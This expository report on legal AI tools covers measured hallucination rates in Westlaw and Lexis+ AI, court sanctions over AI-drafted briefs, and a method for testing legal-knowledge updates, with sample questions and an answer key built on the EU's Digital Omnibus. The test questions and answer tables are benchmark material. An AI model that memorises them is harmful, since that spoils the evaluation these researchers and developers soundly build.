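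The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the tests in April 2024, and LLRX dates LexisNexis's Protégé assistant to January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel to August 2025. The UNC Law Library still gives the old rates in the present tense, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) repeats the figure of one query in six. These rates are good evidence that retrieval alone doesn't prevent false statements of law, but they don't show how often today's tools produce them.

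### A later test of the commercial tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer features of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI that compare the laws of all 50 US states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with the correct answers taken from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI answered 58 percent correctly, and Lexis+ AI, used through Protégé, answered 64 percent correctly. Both scored below the best ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study, which got 66 percent.

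The two tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI tended to answer yes, which produced 596 false positives. Lexis+ AI produced only 97, but it found just 29 percent of the laws it should have. Lexis+ AI's results imply that the survey's answer was yes for about 42 percent of the questions, so a program that always answered no would have scored about 58 percent, the same as Westlaw AI.

Many of Westlaw AI's errors would be misgrounded citations if they appeared in a brief. When asked which states may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly included 20 states, often because it misread laws on deducting child support. For Alaska, it cited real sections on recovering food stamps and on child support, none of which authorised the deduction.

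Lexis+ AI was also inconsistent. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 percent. A lawyer who ran the full survey would have had no sign that a narrower request gave better answers.

STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored highest, at 83 percent. The researchers then checked its apparent errors and found that the government lawyers had overlooked 135 provisions, which raised its score to 92 percent. They didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, but in a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right. A full correction might not raise the two tools' scores, because they would also lose marks for missing any provisions the lawyers had overlooked. Westlaw's limit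 of 300 characters per question also put it at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to cut most of the explanation.

STARA's remaining errors included outdated law. It reported that Michigan calculates benefits from weekly wages, based on a section that covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. The state keeps the old rule in its code for historical reference, so an answer taken entirely from an official, current copy of the statute can still be wrong for a claim made today.

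The test scores answers to yes-or-no questions in one area of law, while the Stanford study checked written answers for any false statement, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the 2024 rates. It does give reason to doubt that newer commercial products have become uniformly reliable.

Newer underlying models don't necessarily solve the problem either. Demir cites a 2026 study in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

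### When the right case is missing

If a search misses the relevant case, the model is left with only the wrong ones. Demir tested what models do then, using 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose from five options what that case had decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right option with a similar decision from another case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

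Most models chose a wrong case anyway. Of the six ordinary language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, in 38 percent of these passages, compared with 81 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o-mini. All six were small or inexpensive, and those with a reasoning mode used its lowest setting, so a stronger model might have done better. Demir tested them without a search tool, and the missing option imitates only one kind of failure. A model that rejects an unrelated case may still accept one that a court has overruled.

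Demir also tried models that return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. One of them, Jev, chose a wrong case only 30 percent of the time, but it also answered "none of these" for 26 percent of the passages where the right option was present. It worked better to accept Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider, another of these models, agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all passages, but raised the share of passages that a person had to review unnecessarily from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Adding pplx-decider raised the cost by only about 1 percent.

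A legal publisher could run a similar check on every citation before showing an answer. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much worse a false citation is than a wasted lookup, and in a court brief it is much worse.

### Court cases involving Westlaw's AI

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit considered a brief that Steven Howe had prepared with a commercial tool. Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his drug trafficking sentence. The judges first suspected AI because the file containing his main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to the opinion as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026). Howe admitted using AI for both of his briefs. They contained quotations that don't appear in any legal authority, as Law360 reported in *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable'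 AI 'Transgressions'* (2026).

The cited authorities were real. In the passages that LLRX reproduces, the court held that this didn't excuse Howe, because he had still submitted false quotations and misleading arguments. He had left the checking to his staff. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

*Farris* shows that a promise of real citations doesn't guarantee accurate quotations. Software could have caught the error by searching the cited case for the quoted words. LLRX infers that Howe used the tool after August 2025, so the brief was probably written with a newer product than any in the Stanford study.

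Demir reports that on 2 October 2026, in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Two cases prove that such errors reach the courts, but they can't show how common the errors are or whether Westlaw's tools are worse than LexisNexis's.

Courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible, whichever tool produced it. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers who don't check every statement and citation may breach their professional duties, but that checking takes up much of the time the tools were supposed to save. This weakens the commercial case for the tools, though the researchers still think they can be valuable as a first step in research.

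### What Charlotin's database can measure

Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI errors contained 1,600 cases from 35 countries by mid-June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Of these, 1,116 were from the United States. By 19 October, the total had reached 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026, according to Demir. More people use AI than a year ago, judges look for its errors more carefully, and volunteers contribute to the database, so the growth doesn't show that the tools have become less accurate.

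Most entries in the data involve general chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. In one typical case, a Louisiana lawyer learned that a draft written with Claude contained invented quotations, asked Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions they came from. AFP reports that specialised legal tools look more reliable in the data, though they can still produce false citations.

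The number of entries can't establish that, because nobody knows how many filings each kind of tool helped produce. Suppose lawyers and litigants wrote 100,000 filings with chatbots and 5,000 with legal research tools, and the database listed 1,000 of the first group and 50 of the second. Chatbots would account for 95 percent of the entries, even though 1 percent of the filings in each group would be listed. People without a lawyer also file many of the listed documents, and few of them are likely to subscribe to Westlaw.

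The database also includes only errors that a court noticed and, with some exceptions, attributed to AI. Misgrounded citations are harder to notice than invented cases. Even so, 933 of the 2,203 entries (42 percent) involve a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. Retrieval mainly removes invented cases, so the errors that remain in commercial tools are the ones courts are more likely to overlook.

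## Testing whether an update took

Law firms and developers can both test an update by putting the same questions to the system before and after it and comparing the answers. A firm can't inspect the weights or the search index behind a tool it rents, and even a developer with full access can't tell from the weights whether a model will apply an amended rule.

### What a successful update does

An update has succeeded when the system does four things:

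- It applies the new rule to the facts that the new rule governs.
- It still applies the old rule to older facts.
- It carries the change into related rules and practical advice.
- It answers questions about other law as well as it did before.

Each of these needs its own score, because an average can hide a complete failure. If an update overwrites the old rule, the system might get every question about older facts wrong and all the others right. A litigator couldn't use that system, yet it would average 75 percent on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question.

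Checking that an update hasn't worsened answers about other law matters for retrieval too. Adding a document doesn't change the model's weights, but the new document can push a more relevant one out of the search results.

### Recitation and stated cutoffs

The quickest test is to ask the system for the text of the amended provision. A correct answer proves little about a fine-tuned model, since the models in *LeKUBE* could recite amended articles that they couldn't apply. In a retrieval system, it shows only that the search can find a provision when the question names it, and most clients don't know which provision they need.

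Asking a model for its training cutoff is also an unreliable test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years too early. Even a correct answer of September 2026 wouldn't show that the model had learned a law from July, because older pages could still outnumber the new ones in its training data. A system with good retrieval may also apply law much newer than its model's cutoff.

A developer might instead ask whether the model knows about a particular amendment, but the model may have learned only a draft. For example, the Digital Omnibus on AI is a regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The AI Act requires companies to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI systems competently. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission first proposed to drop this duty for companies, but the final law kept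 a weaker version. The EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion on the proposal in January 2026, so a model trained that spring could have read plenty about the Omnibus. It might describe the reform in detail and still tell a company that it no longer has any duty regarding AI literacy.

### An answer key for the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus is a useful test case because it moved some dates, reworded some duties, added two bans and left other rules unchanged. The table shows the rules needed to answer the sample questions below.

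| Rule in the AI Act | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for recruitment, credit scoring and other listed uses | start on 2 August 2026 | start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in lifts, toys and certain other regulated products | start on 2 August 2027 | start on 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | companies must ensure it | companies must take measures to support it |
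| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | starts on 2 August 2026 | starts on 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none in the AI Act | start on 2 December 2026 |

The official text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on EUR-Lex confirms the new high-risk dates in recital 40, one of the numbered explanations before the articles. It also confirms that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

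Recital 40 is a less reliable guide to the old dates. It calls 2 August 2026 the initial date for the high-risk duties, but the old Article 113, which set the Act's start dates, gave regulated products an extra year. Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces the old article, so a system with web search could find that web page and give a company the superseded dates.

The amended Article 113 sets the start date of the new bans. Two pages on private websites, *Article 113* and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, reproduce the clause in the same words, and Eduverse cites the EUR-Lex consolidated version of 27 July 2026 as its source. Both copies may contain the same mistake, so the final answer key should cite the article on EUR-Lex itself.

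An answer key based on a law firm's summary can contain errors. Providers of systems that generate text or images must mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, and some have until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), this extra time covers systems placed on the market before 2 December 2026. Recital 38 limits it to systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the same August date. A key based on Data Protection Report's summary would therefore reject the correct answer that a system launched on 1 October 2026 gets no extra time.

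Test questions should also ask when a company must comply with a rule, rather than whether the rule is in force. An EU regulation often enters into force long before companies have to comply with it, and lawyers call the later date its date of application. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk rules apply later, so "Are the high-risk rules in force?" has two defensible answers. Data Protection Report avoids the phrase "in force" for this reason.

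### Sample questions

Each question in the table gives a date, so its answer doesn't depend on the day of the test.

| What it tests | Question | Right answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New date | Under the law on 1 September 2026, when do the high-risk duties start for software that ranks job applicants? | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Case before the new date | A company first sells such a tool to private employers on 15 November 2027. Must the tool meet the high-risk requirements that day? | no | yes |
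| Case after the new date | The same, but the first sale is on 15 December 2027. | yes | no |
| Earlier state of the law | Under the law on 1 July 2026, when would the high-risk duties start for this tool? | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Older facts | In March 2026, did a company have to ensure its staff's AI literacy or only support it? | ensure it | only support it |
| Company timetable | A company will launch a new recruitment tool for private employers in March 2027. Must it meet the high-risk requirements before the launch? | no | yes |
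| Unchanged duty | On 1 October 2026, must a company's chatbot tell customers that it is an AI system? | yes | no, the EU postponed this |
| Enacted but not yet applicable | On 20 November 2026, does Article 5 of the AI Act already ban apps that make intimate images of real people without consent? | no | yes |

The question about 15 December 2027 catches a system that has learned only that the EU postponed the high-risk rules. It can't reveal a stale answer, because the answer is "yes" under both the old and the new text. For recruitment tools, stale answers about whether the duties apply show up only in cases dated from 2 August 2026 to 1 December 2027.

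The question about 1 July 2026 is also limited, because it tests only whether the system can recall the history. Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July, and it replaced the old high-risk dates six days before the first of them arrived, so no company ever had to comply on the old schedule. The literacy duty is a better test of old law on old facts, because companies were subject to the stronger version for almost 18 months. However, the amended Article 113 still gives 2 February 2025 as the start date for the chapter that contains the duty, so a system working only from the consolidated text could wrongly answer that the weaker wording has applied since then.

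The timetable question can also test related rules. Suppose the company launches its tool in March 2027 and is still selling copies in 2028. The European Union explains in recital 39 that the exception depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. Later copies are exempt from the high-risk duties as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the launch slips to January 2028, the tool has to comply from the start. A system that has learned the new date but not its effect on this exception would give the company the wrong plan. The question specifies private employers because systems for public authorities follow a separate rule.

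Questions about industrial machinery are harder. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. A system that has only replaced one date with another will probably say that the AI Act's own requirements apply to an industrial robot from that date.

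The question about the new bans has to name Article 5 of the AI Act. The conduct they prohibit may already be a crime under national law, so a system asked whether it is "legal" in November could correctly answer no.

### Finding where an answer came from

A system may give the correct date and link to Article 113 while still taking the date from the model's weights instead of the supplied text. If so, it will give the old date after the next amendment, even when the collection contains the new one.

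To tell the two apart, a developer can ask the same question without any document, then with the real Article 113, and then with an altered copy. The altered copy might give the date for recruitment tools as 2 March 2029, which appears in no real version. Together, the three answers suggest which source the system used.

| No document | Real text | Altered text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
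| 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 March 2029 | The model learned the old date but follows the text |
| 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 March 2029 | The model learned the new date but follows the text |
| 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | The model answers from its weights |
| 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | The model ignores the text or never receives it |

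If a research tool refuses to answer when the document is missing, that is a good result, because it suggests that the tool won't fill gaps from memory.

The developer has to remove or alter every copy of the date. Recital 40 and law firms' notes in the same collection repeat it, and web search would return it. The invented date should also differ from the old one, 2 August 2026, because the model could get that date from either the altered copy or its training. The developer should run the test on a separate copy of the collection that no client can reach.

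Customers usually can't remove documents from a commercial tool. They can paste the altered provision into the question as a rough substitute, but the tool may treat a user's text differently from its own search results.

If a model follows the altered text, that shows only where its answer came from. Molfetta and colleagues found that the same tendency makes a model easy to mislead with a false statute.

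A separate test should show how the model handles irrelevant text. In *AUTOLAW*'s experiments on Singapore's regulations, one model, Mistral 12B, detected violations less well with retrieved rules than without them. A model given liquor rules and a scenario about misconduct on a train could correctly find no liquor offence and then wrongly conclude that nothing illegal had happened. For the Omnibus, a developer could ask a question about recruitment software, supply the article on chatbots, and check that the answer is no worse than without any document.

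Dates attached to documents can also distort the search. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who gave passages invented publication dates without changing their content. Ranking models moved passages with newer dates up. A developer can check for this by swapping the publication dates of two commentaries on the same provision. If the order of the results changes for a question about 2025, the software is favoring the newer date regardless of content.

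### How firmly a model holds a trained-in rule

A developer can't test fine-tuning or model editing by removing a document, so they have to compare the updated model with the original and check whether the new rule holds for less direct questions. Updated models often fail this check. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o learned the new age for a vaccine but then applied the old one to a patient.

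Good results on new cases can also be misleading. *AUTOLAW* tested ten editing methods for teaching Llama 3.1 to recognise violations of Singaporean regulations, using 80 percent of 3,150 scenarios for editing and the rest for testing. One method, WISE, scored well on both sets. But its score on unrelated reading questions was much lower, and the researchers suspect that the model had come to answer "yes" to everything. Every scenario contained a violation, so "yes" was always right. Including scenarios without a violation would have shown whether the model was doing this.

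For the Omnibus, a developer can test the model with progressively harder prompts. The developer first asks for the new date, then describes a company's plans without mentioning the AI Act. Next, the developer objects that a consultant gave August 2026 as the start date, and finally pastes in an old copy of Article 113. A model that has learned the new rule well should explain that this copy is out of date.

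The EU may change the dates again, so the test also needs a case in which the user supplies a later amendment with its date and official source. The model should accept this amendment and still reject the other text. Rejecting both would show that it resists even well-sourced changes, and accepting both would show that its knowledge of the rule is too easily overridden.

With an open model, the developer can measure the margin directly. If *P* is the probability that the model gives to each date as its answer, the margin is

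*m* = ln (*P*(new date) / *P*(old date)).

The value of *m* is 0 when the model assigns equal probability to the old and new dates. When the new date has 51 percent and the old date 49, *m* is 0.04, and a small change of wording could reverse the answer. At 95 percent and 5, *m* is 2.9. The developer should compute *m* for many wordings and look at the lowest values, since an average can hide a wording that makes the model give the old date.

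### Pairing changes that matter with changes that don't

A model can also change its answer for a bad reason. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test for this with pairs of cases. The answer should change if the two cases differ in a fact that matters legally, such as whether someone acted intentionally or negligently. It should stay the same if they differ only in something irrelevant, such as the defendant's gender, the order of the sentences or an emotional description.

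If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to the original case and *f*(*x*′) its answer to the changed one, the researchers compute two scores:

invariance = share of irrelevant changes where *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

change alignment = share of relevant changes where *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Neither invariance nor change alignment means much alone, because a model that always gives the same answer has perfect invariance, and one that answers at random from a long list of dates has almost perfect change alignment.

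Change alignment also gives credit for any change in the answer, even a wrong one. If the first sale of a recruitment tool moves from November to December 2027, a model that switches from "no" to "only if the tool uses biometric data" gets full credit. Chen and colleagues report separately whether the model chose the right statute, which helps. For an update test, it is simpler to count a pair as passed only if both answers are right.

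Their changes mostly concern the facts of criminal cases. The same design works for legal updates if some pairs change the date or the version of the law:

| Change to the question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| First sale on 15 December 2027 instead of 15 November 2027 | yes |
| Old Article 113 supplied instead of the new one, for a sale in November 2027 | yes |
| A company in Porto instead of Lyon | no |
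| Credit scoring instead of recruitment | no |
| The same facts in a different order | no |

Amendments that change only the wording are useful for the "no" group. In a Thai example from Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the old text divided marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and the new text divides it equally between the spouses. In a 2014 dispute over two plots of land, each side gets half under either version, so a system that changes its answer has reacted to the edit rather than the rule. The "yes" group will probably be harder, as it was for the models that Han and colleagues tested.

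Chen and colleagues also built LexGuard, a system that handles such changes more explicitly. Language models translate statutes into formal conditions that a program can check. One model acting as prosecutor and another as defence extract facts from the case and propose statutes. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, then determines which statutes apply. The researchers report fewer errors caused by manipulative wording and by similarities between statutes.

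In a system like this, a new start date would change one condition, and a developer could see the change. But language models still write the conditions and extract the facts, so the whole system would need the same test questions as any other.

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the analysis of legal changes as a separate task. Its 2,521 questions cover Chinese environmental enforcement from the first complaint to the penalty, and the legal-change task is part of the penalty stage. This task tests whether a model can handle a change that is brought to its attention. Noticing a change unprompted, which the paired questions test, is much harder, as Huang and colleagues found.

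### Scoring the answers

Many of the sample questions need only a date or a yes or no, so a program can grade the outcome. But a system can correctly answer "no" for the wrong reason, such as when it misclassifies recruitment software as not high-risk. A grader should record separately whether the system reached the right outcome, used the right version of the law, cited the right provision and reasoned correctly. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined grades whether a system used the right version of the law.

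The Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, which their own test uses, gives little credit for lucky guesses. An answer with the right verdict but unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point out of 10, less than an answer with the wrong verdict but good reasoning.

On questions with few possible answers, the developer should also correct the score for guessing:

corrected score = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

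Here *p* is the share of right answers and *g* is the share a guesser would get. On yes-or-no questions, 70 percent right becomes 0.4. A system that always says "yes" gets 50 percent on a balanced test, which becomes 0. A system that consistently applies the old rule can score below 0 on questions where the two versions give opposite answers, so a negative score points to stale knowledge rather than confusion.

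Grading the reasoning requires a lawyer or an AI judge, which is a model that grades another model's answers. An AI judge trained before July 2026 could mark a correct new date as an error, so it needs the answer key and the text of the provision. Yang and colleagues give their judge the case, a reference answer and a list of points to look for. The judge then grades each answer's conclusion, coverage of key information, reasoning and practical usefulness.

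Lawyers should mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's grades. Raw agreement can flatter the judge. Suppose both mark 85 percent of answers as correct and agree on 90 percent of them. They would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent by chance, so agreement beyond chance is

*κ* = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61,

on a scale where 1 is perfect. The comparison should cover each criterion separately. The judge that Prior and colleagues used agreed with their expert well on outcomes but much less on the cited provisions. It should also cover answers under the old and the new law separately, since a judge with a preference for newer law would favour the very error that the test is looking for.

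The tests before and after an update have to use the same questions. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 right before and 78 after. It may have fixed 8 answers and broken none. If the update had no real effect, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Or it may have fixed 20 answers and broken 12, in which case the 12 broken answers are the ones to read first. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

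Including questions about unchanged law helps separate the update's effect from other influences. In the Thai experiments, scores on unchanged law barely moved, so the losses on amended law could be traced to the text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also asked every question three times, and with dated search the average scores varied by at most 0.09 points between runs. Scores from a smaller system or a shorter test could vary much more.

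### How many questions are enough

Even a perfect score leaves room for errors. If the true error rate is *p*, a system answers 60 independent questions without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

A system that answers all 60 test questions correctly could still have an error rate of almost 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 3 errors in 60, the upper limit is about 12 percent. To bring that limit below 1 percent, the system has to answer 299 questions without an error.

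These limits apply to each group of questions separately. If a developer divides 60 questions equally among the four parts of a successful update, each part gets 15, and a system with a perfect score on those 15 could still have a true error rate as high as 18 percent. The developer needs 60 questions for each part, or 240 in all, to be as confident about each one as a single set of 60 would allow.

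The questions also have to be independent. Rewordings of one question aren't, because a system that has the wrong date for recruitment tools will probably get most versions of that question wrong. The usual adjustment divides the total number of answers by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of wordings per question and *r* measures how similarly the system does on them. With 10 questions in 6 wordings each and *r* = 0.5, the 60 answers are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. A perfect score is then consistent with an error rate as high as about 16 percent.

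A one-line amendment such as the change to section 574b may not support 60 independent questions. The developer can test it together with other recent amendments, but the result then measures the update process as a whole and doesn't guarantee that the system has any single rule right.

The calculation also assumes that users ask questions like those in the test. Real clients leave out dates, misremember them and mix several problems together, so the error rate in practice will probably be higher.

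### When test answers expire

An answer key becomes outdated as the law changes. The outdated citations in the Thai test set NitiBench include the section on the minimum age for marriage. At the rate NitiBench's citations became outdated, a test with 240 questions that each rely on one provision would have about three more outdated answers each year. A test about the AI Act will probably become outdated faster, because the Act is new and the EU is still adding to it.

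Removing questions about amended law from a test keeps its answer key correct, but the test then can't show whether a model uses outdated law. Prior and colleagues point out that GerLayQA, a collection of German legal questions, excludes those whose statutes had changed. The tax part of NitiBench has a similar problem. Akarajaradwong and colleagues restricted it to rulings that match the latest Revenue Code, which kept its citations current but left only 50 questions.

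Test questions work better when they specify the date of the law they ask about. The answer to "When do the high-risk duties start for recruitment software?" changes each time the EU moves the date, while the answer to "Under the law on 1 September 2026, when do they start?" changes only if a later law applies retroactively. A developer also needs some undated questions, because users ask them. For each of these, the answer key should record the provision, the version, the day someone last checked the answer and the next day on which it could change.

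For the Omnibus, several of those days are already known. The correct answer about the new bans changes on 2 December 2026. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify which high-risk requirements it will relax for certain regulated products. It can do this in a separate act, so a developer who monitors only Article 113 would miss the change. The high-risk duties then start in December 2027 and August 2028. The developer should rerun the affected questions on each of these days, and whenever the EU amends or corrects the Act.

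The test should be run again when the system changes, even if the law has not. A new model, a new search index or a change to the standing instructions can make a previously correct answer wrong, so each calls for the full set of questions, including those about law the update didn't cover.

Questions can also lose their value by becoming public, because a model that has trained on them may answer correctly only from memory. Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore keep the 500 questions for their public ranking secret. They add a distinctive string of characters to the files they do publish so that developers can filter the material out of training data. A law firm can protect its own test by keeping the answer key off the web and writing some new questions for every run.
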